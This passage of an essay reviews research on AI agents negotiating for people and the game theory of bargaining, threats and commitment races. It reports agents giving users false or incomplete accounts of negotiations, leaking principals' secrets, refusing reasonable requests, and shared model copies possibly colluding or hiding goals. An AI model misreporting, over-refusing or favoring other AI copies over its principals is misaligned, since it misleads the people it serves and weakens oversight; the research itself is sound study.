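*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. Most of the models were newer than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which date from 2024. In each negotiation, a buyer and a seller take turns proposing an order quantity and a total price. Only the buyer knows whether demand for the product is high or low. In theory, the seller can learn this from which offers the buyer accepts, and a buyer with low demand can prove it by proposing terms that a buyer with high demand wouldn't want. Liang and Xu compared the models' play with the game's equilibrium, in which both sides draw these conclusions correctly.

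The models reached a deal 98.9% of the time. Before counting any cost of delay, they achieved 95.4% of the largest possible gain, and the best models achieved nearly 99%. These shares are much higher than in the chip game, but here there were only two parties, and the instructions gave them all the facts about costs and demand except the buyer's secret.

The models were slow, however, taking about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium play. In the experiment, each extra round reduced the deal's value to a party by between 10% and 60%. After these losses, the models kept 66% of the possible gain, compared with 96% in equilibrium. A round between real AI negotiators takes seconds, so delay would usually reduce their gains much less, unless a person has to approve each offer.

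The weakest model from each company also made deals that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations on average, compared with 0.6% for the middle models and none for the best. If the principal's costs are known, a few lines of ordinary code could prevent this by calculating a deal's profit before the model accepts it.

The principal's instructions mattered much more in Liang and Xu's experiment than in Project Deal. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side would lose by waiting. Among the factors the experiment varied, these figures explained 90% of the differences in how the agents split the gain. This is compatible with Anthropic's result because an instruction to be tough only changes how an agent talks, while an announced ability to wait gives the other side a reason to concede. But a principal can choose what to announce, which may be quite different from what it would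 actually lose by waiting.

### Learning what the principal wants

In the chip game, the computer gives each player its exact value for every chip. A real negotiator has to learn these values from a person who may not know them. Shahidi and colleagues point out that people can't state all their preferences, and that an agent may misunderstand those they do state. They expect preferences to be easiest to convey when few things matter. A home seller mostly cares about the price and how long the sale takes, while a buyer may care about the commute, schools, layout, neighbors and dozens of other things.

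One of the agents in Project Deal bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had understood his taste very well from a short interview, but it didn't know what he owned. Longer interviews and access to his records would have helped. An agent can also pick up preferences its principal has never put into words, for instance by noticing that a home buyer keeps going back to houses near parks.

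Someone who wants flexible influence is harder to represent because they haven't decided what to use it for. A negotiator can safely seek more money or computing power for them. It has much less basis for judging an offer if the other side proposes a large payment for something irreversible, such as permission to build on the last wild stretch of a coast.

Telling the negotiator more can also lead to a worse deal. Zhu, Sun and colleagues found that buyers' agents with large budgets got smaller discounts on the same products than agents with small budgets, although all were told to get the lowest price. A principal might therefore do better to set its agent's spending limit below what the principal can afford, and raise it only if the negotiations stall.

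The user can also stay involved while the agents bargain. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested this in 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven games. Some agents got a written description of the user's preferences and bargained alone. Others had to ask the user about those preferences, could consult the user at any time, and needed the user's consent to close a deal. Another language model played the user. Agents that could consult the user earned 13.7% more on average. The gain was 7% when the user took part only in an opening conversation, and there was no gain when the user only ever told the agent to use its own judgment.

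The benefits came mostly in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Agents with a user earned 36% more when haggling over the price of a single good and 26% more when splitting $100. Having a user made no significant difference in two games where players divide several kinds of items and can both gain by giving up what they value less. So consulting the user seems to have mainly helped agents get a bigger share. Only one side had a user in these comparisons, and if both had one, much of the advantage might cancel out.

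### How much to leave to the negotiator

People generally don't want to hand over control, even when they might gain by it. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play the chip game with three kinds of AI help. An adviser recommended a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on the player's own plan. A delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't stop it. Gemini 2.5 Flash provided all three, and players chose each turn whether to use the help. Afterward, 44% said they would choose the adviser in future, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while the rest wanted no AI.

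Groups with access to the delegate achieved about 8 percentage points more of the possible gain than groups without AI in the earlier study. Access to the adviser or coach brought almost no improvement. The delegate's advantage is only suggestive, because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing three kinds of help.

Zhu, Thain and colleagues think the delegate did better because people weakened the AI's proposals when they could. Players changed about 29% of the adviser's proposals before sending them, and 70% of those who consulted the coach ignored its comments. But the trades that came from AI-assisted proposals were almost as good with the adviser as with the delegate. The larger difference was in the proposals people made without help, which produced about 16% more joint gain per trade in the delegate games. Perhaps the delegates' trades left better opportunities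 for everyone else, or perhaps the better players chose to make their own proposals when the only alternative was giving up control. Players also had just 60 seconds per turn and spent about ten of them waiting for the AI, which left little time to consider its advice.

As a compromise, Zhu, Thain and colleagues suggest letting the negotiator go ahead unless its principal objects within a set time. This saves the principal from approving every small deal, but it would help little if the principal felt obliged to check each one anyway.

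Approval is also only useful if principals know what they are approving. Pan and colleagues found that agents gave their users false or incomplete reports of the negotiation in 13% of runs. One agent told its user that the seller had refused to lower the price, when the seller had never said so. Another said it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's offer instead, and then blamed "the system". Claude Haiku 4.5 misled or unfairly pressured its user at least once in half of all runs, compared with fewer than 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra. This behavior did not earn the agents more, so it was probably a mistake rather than a strategy. The neutral system could reduce the problem by sending each principal the exact terms and the history of offers, so nobody has to rely on the negotiator's summary.

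### Pressure from the other side

Language models are trained to be helpful to whoever they are talking to, which is a problem when they negotiate with someone whose interests conflict with their principal's. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of an agent selling a used car. The owner would accept as little as $12,000 but has told the agent to keep this secret. When the buyer asks for the lowest price the owner would take, the agent reveals it. The buyer then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of $11,500, and the agent accepts, adding that the owner seems eager to sell.

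Li and Shi tested 13 models on situations like this. They included legitimate requests from the principal so that a model couldn't do well by refusing everything. Nine models failed their principals in at most 20% of cases. Three failed in more than half, nearly always because they refused to do something reasonable, such as summarizing the principal's own notes. Better instructions or extra training reduced leaks but increased refusals. None of the methods Li and Shi tried produced an agent that was very good at both avoiding leaks and carrying out legitimate requests.

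The coalition could also limit what negotiators can say to each other. If they exchange only numbers, neither can flatter the other or invent a deadline. Liang and Xu tried this and found that the models still reached good deals, but the split changed. When both sides used GPT-5-mini, for example, the buyer's share rose from 42% to 51%. Numbers alone are not enough for complicated deals, in which negotiators must explain what their principals need before they can find terms that suit everyone.

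An AI negotiator may get worse terms because it is an AI, even if nobody can manipulate it. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,234 people played a game where at least two of three players must agree on how to split 12 points. The screen labeled each opponent as human or AI, though all were human. In groups with both labels, players labeled AI earned about 18% less. When players labeled human faced one opponent of each kind, their opening offers gave an average of 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". The gap was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person, so the people whom AI negotiators represent would probably bear the loss.

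In groups where everyone was labeled as AI, players earned only about 5% less than in groups where everyone was labeled as human. The disadvantage may therefore shrink as more people use AI negotiators, but it gives people a reason not to be among the first to use them.

### Deals the principal disowns

Sooner or later a negotiator will agree to something its principal dislikes. If the principal can cancel, the other side can't rely on the deal. Suppose A's agent buys goods for $100, and a week later their market price is equally likely to be $80 or $120. If A can cancel after seeing the price by claiming that its agent made a mistake, A keeps the goods when they are worth $120 and cancels when they are worth $80. On average A gains $10 and the seller loses $10. Sellers would respond by charging more or refusing to deal with agents.

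If the principal can never cancel a deal its agent made, it bears the loss from every error the agent makes, including errors the other side caused on purpose. Shahidi and colleagues note that people still disagree about whether the person who delegates a decision or the company that built the agent should be responsible.

The parties could avoid much of this by agreeing in advance on what each negotiator is authorized to sign. For instance, A's agent might be able to close purchases of up to $10,000 by itself, while larger ones become binding only when A approves them. A would have to reveal only the size of deal its agent can close, not what it is willing to pay for any particular item. For larger deals, both sides could have the same deadline to withdraw, set before either learns anything new. An AI arbitrator could handle the remaining disputes, such as whether the other side tricked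 the agent. None of this helps when a principal approves a deal and later changes its mind about what it wants, which is likely to be common in agreements that last for decades.

### Sharing one model

A coalition could remove much of the inequality between negotiators by giving every member the same model. Nobody would then lose money because they had Haiku and the other side had Opus. Members would also find it harder to get out of a deal by arguing that their agent was weaker than the other side's.

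Using the same model on both sides doesn't guarantee an even split. When Liang and Xu had models bargain with copies of themselves, buyers got on average 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. With a model that gives buyers 70%, a member that buys as much as it sells would get about half overall, but a member that only sells would get 30%. The coalition would have to choose a model that treats both roles alike, or compensate members who are usually in the worse role. Richer members might also pay for their copies to think longer, or hire experts to write better instructions.

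Using the same model for every principal's agent does little to help the agents learn what each principal wants, and it makes manipulation more dangerous. A message that persuades one copy to give in would probably work on the others. An outsider who can get hold of the model could try thousands of messages on their own copy, then use the best one against every principal on the same day. If the model tends to misunderstand people in a particular way, it will make the same mistake for all of them, and no principal will have a different agent whose results might reveal the mistake.

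Members would also depend on whoever trained the model, who could train it to slightly favor certain firms or countries in every deal. Project Deal suggests that the people on the losing side might never notice. The copies might also favor each other over the people they represent. Most of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated once they believed the other player was similar enough. That helps avoid conflict, but a principal would not want it when the other side is asking for too much.

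In the worst case, the model has a goal of its own that its developers failed to detect. The negotiators, all copies of that model, would then pursue the same goal, and the coalition would have put a rival in charge of its internal bargaining. Using models from several developers would reduce this risk but bring back some inequality. When Liang and Xu paired leading models from different companies, swapping the buyer and seller roles changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points.

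## Dividing the gains, and commitments used as threats

Suppose principals A and B have solved every problem discussed so far. An enforcer will carry out any deal they sign, each knows exactly what the other wants, and their negotiators are equally good. They have 100 to divide. If they don't agree, A gets 20 and B gets 10, so a deal gains them 70 in total.

Any split that gives A between 20 and 90 leaves neither worse off than no deal. A wants 90, while B wants A to get only 20. Enforcement and information don't determine which split they choose. Each can refuse everything except its favorite split and wait for the other to give way. If both do this, they lose the 70 they would have gained from a deal. Programs that can read each other have the same problem, since they can sustain almost any split as an equilibrium. A unified rival doesn't, because its copies don't care which of them holds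 the resources.

### Two rules for a fair split

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash looked for a rule that would pick one deal in any situation like this. He required it to have four properties:

- Efficiency: no other available deal is better for one party and at least as good for the other.
- Symmetry: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they get the same.
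- Independence of units: changing the scale on which we measure a party's utility doesn't change the deal.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some deals become unavailable but the chosen one doesn't, the choice stays the same.

Only one rule, the *Nash bargaining solution*, has all four properties. It picks the deal that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their disagreement points. If A gets *x*, the product is (*x* − 20)(90 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 55. So A gets 55, B gets 45, and each gains 35.

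The rule uses utilities instead of money, which favors whoever is less risk-averse. Suppose two people are dividing $100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. The first values every dollar equally, while the second is risk-averse, with a utility equal to the square root of the amount received. If *x* is the first person's share, the rule maximizes *x*√(100 − *x*), which gives that person about $67. The second person would get more by hiding their risk aversion.

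In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the last of Nash's properties with a requirement that a party not end up worse off when the options expand in its favor. Their rule gives both parties the same fraction of the most each could gain. In the example, each could gain at most 70, so the split is again 55–45.

The two rules give different results if B has no use for more than 62.5. B can then gain at most 52.5, while A can still gain 70. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party four-sevenths of its maximum gain, which is 40 for A and 30 for B, so A gets 60 and B gets 40. Nash's rule still gives A 55 and B 45, because B's limit removes only deals that the rule would not have chosen.

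Both rules are reasonable, but A can appeal to one and B to the other. A then asks for 60 and B for 45, so their demands exceed the 100 available by 5, even though each thinks its own demand is fair.

### Threats that change the fallback

Since both rules start from the disagreement point, a party can gain by moving it. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his theory to situations in which the parties can make threats. Suppose B can commit to an action that would cut A's fallback from 20 to 0 and B's own from 10 to 5 if there is no deal. A deal would now give them 95 more in total than their fallbacks. Nash's rule splits that gain equally, so A gets 47.5 and B gets 52.5. B is 7.5 better off than without the threat, and if A accepts, B never has to carry it out.

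With a fixed total of 100, A's share under Nash's rule is (100 + *d*ₐ − *d*ᵦ)/2, where *d*ₐ and *d*ᵦ are the two fallbacks. Either side therefore gains from any credible threat that would hurt the other side more than itself. If A answers B's threat with one that moves the fallbacks to −20 and −30, the split returns to 55–45, but a breakdown would now lose them 150 in total instead of 70.

B's threat would be weak without a commitment device, because A knows that carrying it out after a refusal would only leave B worse off by 5. The readable code and deposits that make promises credible can also make threats credible. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money at a cost to her of $500, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. If she hands the button to a program that will press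 it unless the money arrives, Bob loses less by paying.

This is extortion, and it can be profitable even if most victims refuse. Alice gains $1,000 when Bob pays and loses $500 when he doesn't, so she profits on average if the chance that he pays is above one-third. A coalition's enforcer can refuse to enforce such contracts, but Alice doesn't need an enforcer if she can prove what software her own machine is running.

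In the seventh failure on Christiano's list, a minority with 1% of the world's resources extorts the majority by threatening to destroy everything unless it gets half. The majority can't copy this strategy. If 99 other groups also each demanded half, the demands would total 50 times the world's resources, and these groups also want the world to survive.

Suppose the majority thinks the minority would carry out the threat with probability *q*. Refusing leaves the majority with 99(1 − *q*) on average and giving in leaves it with 50, so giving in looks better once *q* is above about 49%. But giving in once would encourage every other group with such a weapon, including groups within the majority, to make the same demand. The majority would do better to stop small groups from getting the means of destruction.

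### The race to commit first

Demands can be as dangerous as threats. Suppose A and B each get nothing without a deal, and A binds itself to accept no less than 60 of the 100. B's best response is to take 40. But if B also binds itself to 60 before either sees the other's commitment, both get nothing. In its 2026 research agenda on bargaining, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems in this position. Each locks a successor into demanding 60%, and neither can verify the other's commitment until it is too late.

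Making the commitments conditional may not solve this problem, according to the agenda. Each system could demand 60% unless it finds that the other has already made an incompatible demand. But a system that will back down when it sees a high demand gives others a reason to make one, so each may prefer to commit unconditionally.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents who care only about consequences will threaten anyone who might give in, and will give in to anyone whose threat is credible. In the game of chicken, where two drivers head toward each other, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. Being first depends less on when an agent commits than on what it knew when it committed. An agent that has learned of another's commitment will adapt to it, so each agent has a reason to commit before it has learned or thought very much.

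In his example of how this could end badly, two AI systems reason briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Although neither ever sought more than was fair by its own standard, they are locked into all-out war when they meet years later.

Kokotajlo argues that even a system clever enough to be dangerous could fail to avoid this problem, because the pressure to commit early acts before the system has become wise enough to resist it. He isn't reassured that costly fights are rare among people, since people can't rewrite themselves. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Luckily, she had no way to bind herself to carry out the threat.

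Another suggestion is that reflective agents would adopt a policy of never giving in to threats, so that nobody would gain by threatening them. A commenter under Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda objected that the threatener may have committed earlier, expecting a different policy. The policy deters only threateners who learn of it before they commit. The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an agent could resist the influence of another party's commitments by refusing to simulate that party until it had made its own. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw, and then claimed only that the proposal could stop a small overlap in demands from becoming a disaster.

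Kokotajlo has the stronger argument in this exchange, since becoming wiser later doesn't undo an earlier commitment. But he isn't certain that the problem is big, and much depends on what developers let their systems do before those systems have reflected.

Some precautions would limit the damage. When A asks for 60 and B thinks 55 is fair, B could accept with a probability of just under 87.5% and otherwise walk away. Since A's fallback is 20, A can then expect slightly less than 0.875 × 60 + 0.125 × 20 = 55, and gains nothing by asking for more than B thinks fair. If they honestly disagree about what is fair, they lose about one deal in eight instead of all of them. A coalition could also require a waiting period before any commitment takes effect, so that members can withdraw demands that turn out to be incompatible. This works only for commitments that members register, and each member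 might then wait for the others to withdraw first.

### Making conflict less costly for everyone

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed in 2022 that the parties could agree to change what happens when they fail to agree, instead of trying to agree on a split. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. In Wei Dai's example, replacing a war with a die roll at the same odds would be one such change if an enforcer could hold the loser to the result, and the two countries wouldn't have to decide who deserves the territory.

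This avoids an obstacle to ordinary settlements. If each party expects the other to back down, each expects to get most of the prize, so no split can satisfy both. But they can still agree that a war would be worse than a lottery with the same odds.

DiGiovanni and colleagues build such improvements from programs that can renegotiate. An example from Center on Long-Term Risk has two AI systems bargaining over the values of a joint successor. A demands a 50% share. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Renegotiation would work like this:

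1. Each side writes a default program that makes the demands it would have made anyway.
2. Each puts its default inside a larger program that reads the other side's code. If the other program can't renegotiate, the larger program just runs the default.
3. If both can renegotiate, they work out what the two defaults would do to each other. Here, B would set off the device.
4. Each program names the outcomes it would accept that are no worse for either side than this one. Both might name a struggle for control without the device.
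5. If the programs have named any of the same outcomes, a rule fixed in advance picks one that the others don't improve on for both sides. Otherwise the default outcome stands.

Neither side has lowered its demand, so neither has weakened its position. Similarly, the two assistants that couldn't agree on a meeting time could fall back on slot 3, which is worth 1 to each principal.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, self-interested parties will accept enough renegotiation to give each party at least its payoff in the efficient outcome it likes least. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1 for each principal. Intuitively, A can safely offer B a way out that is no better for B than giving in completely, because such an offer gives B no reason to bargain harder.

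This guarantee can be weak. When A and B divide 100 with nothing to fall back on, the efficient outcome A likes least is the one in which B takes everything. A's guaranteed minimum is therefore 0, as is B's by the same reasoning, and 0 is what each gets if both demand 60. Renegotiation of this kind protects the parties from outcomes worse than surrender, such as a devastating war, but it doesn't ensure that they divide the 100. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that no higher minimum holds in general, because there are always some beliefs about the other side that lead the parties to settle for no more than this.

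The proof assumes that the parties can read each other's programs exactly, that they submit them independently, and that neither expects the other to treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate. The last assumption is the most doubtful. Center on Long-Term Risk notes that the published program offers to renegotiate even with opponents that bargain harder because of the offer. Withholding the offer from those opponents should solve this, but nobody has yet confirmed that formally.

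If conflict does less damage, principals may demand more in the first place, much as insurance can make people careless. The agenda considers two safeguards. The first would require a party to make the same demands as if the other side had refused to renegotiate, and the second would require the same demands as if the party had known about that refusal before setting them. Someone who demands 60% without knowing whether the other side will refuse, but would have demanded only 50% had they expected a refusal, meets the first standard and violates the second. Researchers haven't settled which standard the other side should insist on.

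### Improvements without readable code

Human principals can't show each other their source code, so *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can check afterward from what the parties did. Courts can enforce such commitments, and a party that breaks one damages its reputation.

In a *token game*, the parties write down a move instead of making it. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example that we can read as two firms, A and B, disputing a market. Each can insist or back down. B can also leave the market, which is worth 8 to A and 0 to B. B would never choose to leave on its own, since backing down always gets it at least 1. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

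| Moves | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both insist | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A insists, B backs down | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A backs down, B insists | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both back down | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The firms first sign a contract that sets what they will do for each pair of written moves. Then each writes "insist" or "back down" in private, and they reveal their choices at the same time. If A wrote "insist" and B wrote "back down", B leaves the market and A pays B 3 of the 8, so A gets 5 and B gets 3. If both wrote "insist", they draw lots, with a 5/12 chance of a real fight and a 7/12 chance that both back down, which gives each firm −2 on average.

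Every payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5. The firms therefore face the same strategic choice as before, and each outcome is at least as good for both as the one it replaces. A and B can agree to play the token game even if each is sure that the other will back down.

The argument assumes that no player picks a move that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that players treat two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is reasonable for agents that maximize expected utility, but a person who is terrified of −9 and not of −2 might insist more often in the token game, and end up in a fight that would otherwise not have happened.

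The parties also need some unused value to share. Here it comes from B's departure, which raises the total from 6 to 8. Without that option, every result except a fight already totals 6, and payments between the firms can't improve on all four results at once. For this case, Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest selling a bet to an outsider. If both firms write "insist", they back down instead of fighting and pay the outsider a total of 24, which leaves each with −9, as if they had fought. An outsider who thinks this has a 1 in 36 chance would pay up to 2/3 for the bet, and the firms keep that price whatever happens. The outsider must have no influence over the firms, since anyone holding the bet would profit from provoking a quarrel.

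Several safe improvements are often available, so the parties have to bargain over which to use. In simulations of random two-player games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments made improvements in token games much more common but tended to make them harder to agree on.

### Redirecting threats

Oesterheld proposed an earlier way to deal with extortion in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. A principal gives its agent a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal whose only purpose is to attract threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rival who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves a market. Bob instructs his agent to care as much about preventing the rival from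 burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. The rival can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and the rival carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

The researchers tested this on language models in 101 scenarios. They wanted each model to give in to threats to burn money exactly as often as to ordinary threats. Explaining the idea in the prompt worked poorly. Training GPT-3.5 on examples worked much better, as did a procedure in which a model first decided whether a message contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote the threat as an ordinary one, and finally answered the rewritten message without seeing the original. This procedure also had the fewest side effects in situations without threats, where it changed the models' choices by about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for training.

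These models are now old, and the agents could only give in or refuse. A more basic weakness was that, before the main tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones until the researchers told them not to.

A surrogate goal makes failed bargaining less harmful, but it doesn't reduce what Bob's agent gives away. It works only if the rival believes that the agent really cares about burned money. If the agent cares equally about the surrogate and its original goal, the rival has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, so the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate.

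### Agreeing on a rule in advance

The parties could avoid much of this by choosing a rule before they know what positions they will be in. Suppose A and B expect many joint projects. In each one, the first party has a fallback of 20 and the second has a fallback of 10, and A and B are equally likely to be either party. Nash's rule gives the first party 55 and the second 45, so A and B each expect 50 per project. In the version where the second party can't use more than 62.5, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives 60 and 40, and each still expects 50. Neither therefore has much to gain beforehand by arguing for one rule over the other.

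The rule could also remove the reward for threats by defining each party's fallback as what it would have had if nobody had prepared to hurt anyone. B's threat to cut the fallbacks to 0 and 5 would then leave the split at 55–45, so B would have no reason to build the means of carrying it out.

But principals already know a lot about their positions. A government that owns most of a coalition's computing power expects to have the better fallback for years, and will favor rules that reward a strong fallback. The enforcer would again have to stop members from leaving once they knew they were strong. The members must also agree on what counts as a threat. If A stops selling chips to B during a negotiation, B may call it a threat, while A says it has found a better customer.

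## Jointly built agents that carry out a bargained compromise

Once A and B have agreed on terms, someone has to apply them to decisions that neither foresaw, perhaps for decades. If each leaves this to its own AI system, each system will interpret the terms in its own principal's favor. A and B could instead set up a *compromise agent*, a new agent to carry out the terms. The coalition would then have a single decision-maker for the matters that agent handles, much as a unified rival does.

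Building a joint agent is a smaller step than a merger, in which both parties would put everything they have into the successor. Two firms might put a joint agent in charge of a shared data center and give it only the money and passwords it needs for that. Each firm keeps its other assets, its own values and its own AI system, and can use them to check on the joint agent. But the difference shrinks as the agent's mandate grows. If the joint agent holds 95% of what each firm used to own, each firm still has its own AI system, but that system has few resources left to respond with if the agent turns out badly.

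In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) give a reason to want joint agents to work well. If two nations can't agree on what a shared AI system should do, each may build its own, and the resulting race would leave less time to make either system safe.

### From fixed treaties to shared goals

Compromise agents differ mainly in how much they decide for themselves.

| Kind of agent | What the principals have to settle first | What the agent does |
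|---|---|---|
| Treaty executor | The exact terms | Carries out the terms |
| Joint venture | Who votes on what, who can veto, how to share the proceeds | Runs daily operations |
| Lottery | The stakes, the odds, and what the winner will owe the losers | Holds the pool, draws a winner and hands over control |
| Weighted-sum maximizer | What each of them wants, and how much each one's wishes count | Decides everything within its mandate |

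A treaty executor might collect 2% of each member's computing power, use it to run an agreed set of safety tests, and publish the results. Its rules can be short enough for every member to check. But when something happens that the treaty doesn't cover, the executor has no basis for a decision, and the members must negotiate again.

A joint venture handles surprises better because its members can vote on them. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes that mid-sized economies pool their AI development. A state that adopts American or Chinese systems risks data theft, withheld capabilities and bad terms of trade, but limiting its use of them may leave it behind economically and militarily. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* compares an international project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people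 across most tasks, with one run by the United States alone. The international project would put more limits on any single country's power and would be more likely to share the benefits formally, but it would also add bureaucracy that a unified rival avoids.

A lottery removes this friction by giving one party control of the whole pool. Suppose ten principals each hold 1% of the world's resources and, as in the earlier example, the pool grows 8% a year under joint control and 10% under a single owner. After 25 years, the pool is 58% larger under a single owner. Each principal has a one in ten chance of being that owner, so their expected holdings are also 58% larger, although nine of the ten end up with nothing.

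Christiano is optimistic about disunity because people can use votes, joint ventures and lotteries before they know what they ultimately want. Members of a joint venture can vote to overrule certain uses of what it produces. They can also collect the stakes for a lottery now and hold the draw much later, which gives them time to become wiser and to bargain over how to use the winnings before anyone knows who will win.

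All of this requires some trust. A member could threaten to do something terrible with its share unless the others make concessions, and a lottery winner could make the same threat with the entire pool. Bargaining before the draw helps only if something enforces the bargain afterward. This is the reason for Christiano's caveat about similar preferences and trust. Two hostile governments entering a lottery would each have to accept an even chance of being at the other's mercy.

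### Adding up what the principals want

An agent that pursues an explicit goal can act without waiting for votes. The standard argument for making that goal a weighted sum comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*. Harsanyi's theorem has three assumptions:

- Each member ranks gambles by expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
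- The group, or an agent acting for it, also ranks gambles by expected utility.
- If every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, apart from a constant that doesn't affect any decision. As *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes, Harsanyi stated the last condition in terms of indifference. Alone, this version would allow some weights to be zero or negative. The weights can't be negative if the group must also prefer whatever its members all prefer.

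The case of two principals, A and B, helps explain why the sum appears. Each policy the agent could follow is a point on a graph, with A's expected utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical. The agent can also choose between two policies at random, which lets it reach every point on the line between them, so the set of reachable points has no dents. At any efficient point, where neither principal can gain without the other losing, a straight line therefore touches the edge of the set without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the weights in the sum.

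The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Even an agent that gives A all the weight is efficient. The principals have to bargain over the weights, and they must first agree on a scale for each one's utilities, because doubling all of A's utilities has the same effect as doubling A's weight.

### Principals who expect different things

Harsanyi's result also needs A and B to agree on how likely each outcome is. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what an efficient agent does when they disagree. At each step it chooses the action that maximizes

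*w*₁ · P₁ · E₁[U₁] + *w*₂ · P₂ · E₂[U₂].

*w*₁ is A's starting weight, P₁ is the probability of the agent's observations so far under A's original beliefs, and E₁[U₁] is the utility that A would now expect from the action. The other three terms are the same quantities for B. So the agent judges what is good for each principal by that principal's own beliefs, and it shifts weight toward whoever predicted its observations better.

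Suppose A and B start with a weight of 0.5 each, and A thinks rain tomorrow is 80% likely while B thinks it is 40% likely. If it rains, the agent multiplies A's weight by 0.8 and B's by 0.4, which gives 0.4 and 0.2. It then divides each by their total, so A's new weight is 2/3 and B's is 1/3. If it stays dry, the agent instead multiplies by the probabilities they gave to dry weather, 0.2 and 0.6. This gives 0.1 and 0.3, so A's new weight is 1/4 and B's is 3/4.

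Both principals can want to bet on the weather even if neither cares about it. A thinks rain is likely, so A is glad to have more influence if it rains in return for less if it doesn't, and B is glad to take the other side. By its own beliefs, each expects an average weight of 7/12, or about 58%, up from one half. Both therefore prefer the bet to an agreement that keeps the weights fixed.

Critch and Russell show how such a bet can benefit both principals. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the color, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot with fixed weights can't give both of them 27, because it either always splits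 the cake or, if the weights are unequal enough, gives the whole cake to the same person whatever the color.

If a jointly built agent averages its principals' beliefs, they can expect to do worse than if they had acted separately. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) gives an example in which two AI systems find a locked safe. Each try at the combination costs $1, which either system could otherwise spend on something worth 2 to it, and the contents are worth 3. Each system is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. Separately, each would try its own guess, since 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2. A merged agent with averaged beliefs would give each guess a probability of 45%, value it at 1.35, and try neither. The two systems can foresee this, so they would refuse to merge. An agent following Critch's rule would try both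 guesses if each system paid for its own guess and kept whatever that guess won.

Critch's result assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. If A suspects that B has better weather data, A should revise its forecast before betting on it. A might also give up some weight in exchange for the data. Critch leaves the design of such trades to future work.

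### Regretting the bet

These bets can quickly shift most of the weight to one side. Suppose the agreement covers ten days, A and B make the same forecasts for each, and it rains on eight. Each wet day doubles the ratio of A's weight to B's, and each dry day divides it by three. After ten days the ratio is 2⁸/3², or about 28 to 1, and B has 3.4% of the weight.

B accepted this arrangement because it looked good given B's beliefs. Now that the bets are settled, B has nothing to gain by honoring them. B might concede that A was right about the weather and still see no reason why its people's interests should count for so little. Critch and Russell acknowledge this problem, and expect contracts that settle bets to be more attractive provided the principals are still willing to uphold them afterward. If B can back out after losing, A will foresee this and the bet is worthless. A and B could agree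 that neither weight will ever fall below, say, 1/4. Each would give up part of its expected gain, but the loser would have less reason to rebel.

A reader raised Critch's result under Wei Dai's 2019 post on coordination. Dai replied that AI systems able to merge would use decision procedures that are "closed under" merging, meaning that combining two such agents would produce another of the same kind. Dai suspected that *updateless decision theory* might already be such a procedure, but admitted not having thought about it much. An agent that follows this theory chooses the policy that looks best by its original beliefs and keeps to it whatever it later learns. It would still see a loss of weight after rain as its side of a good bet.

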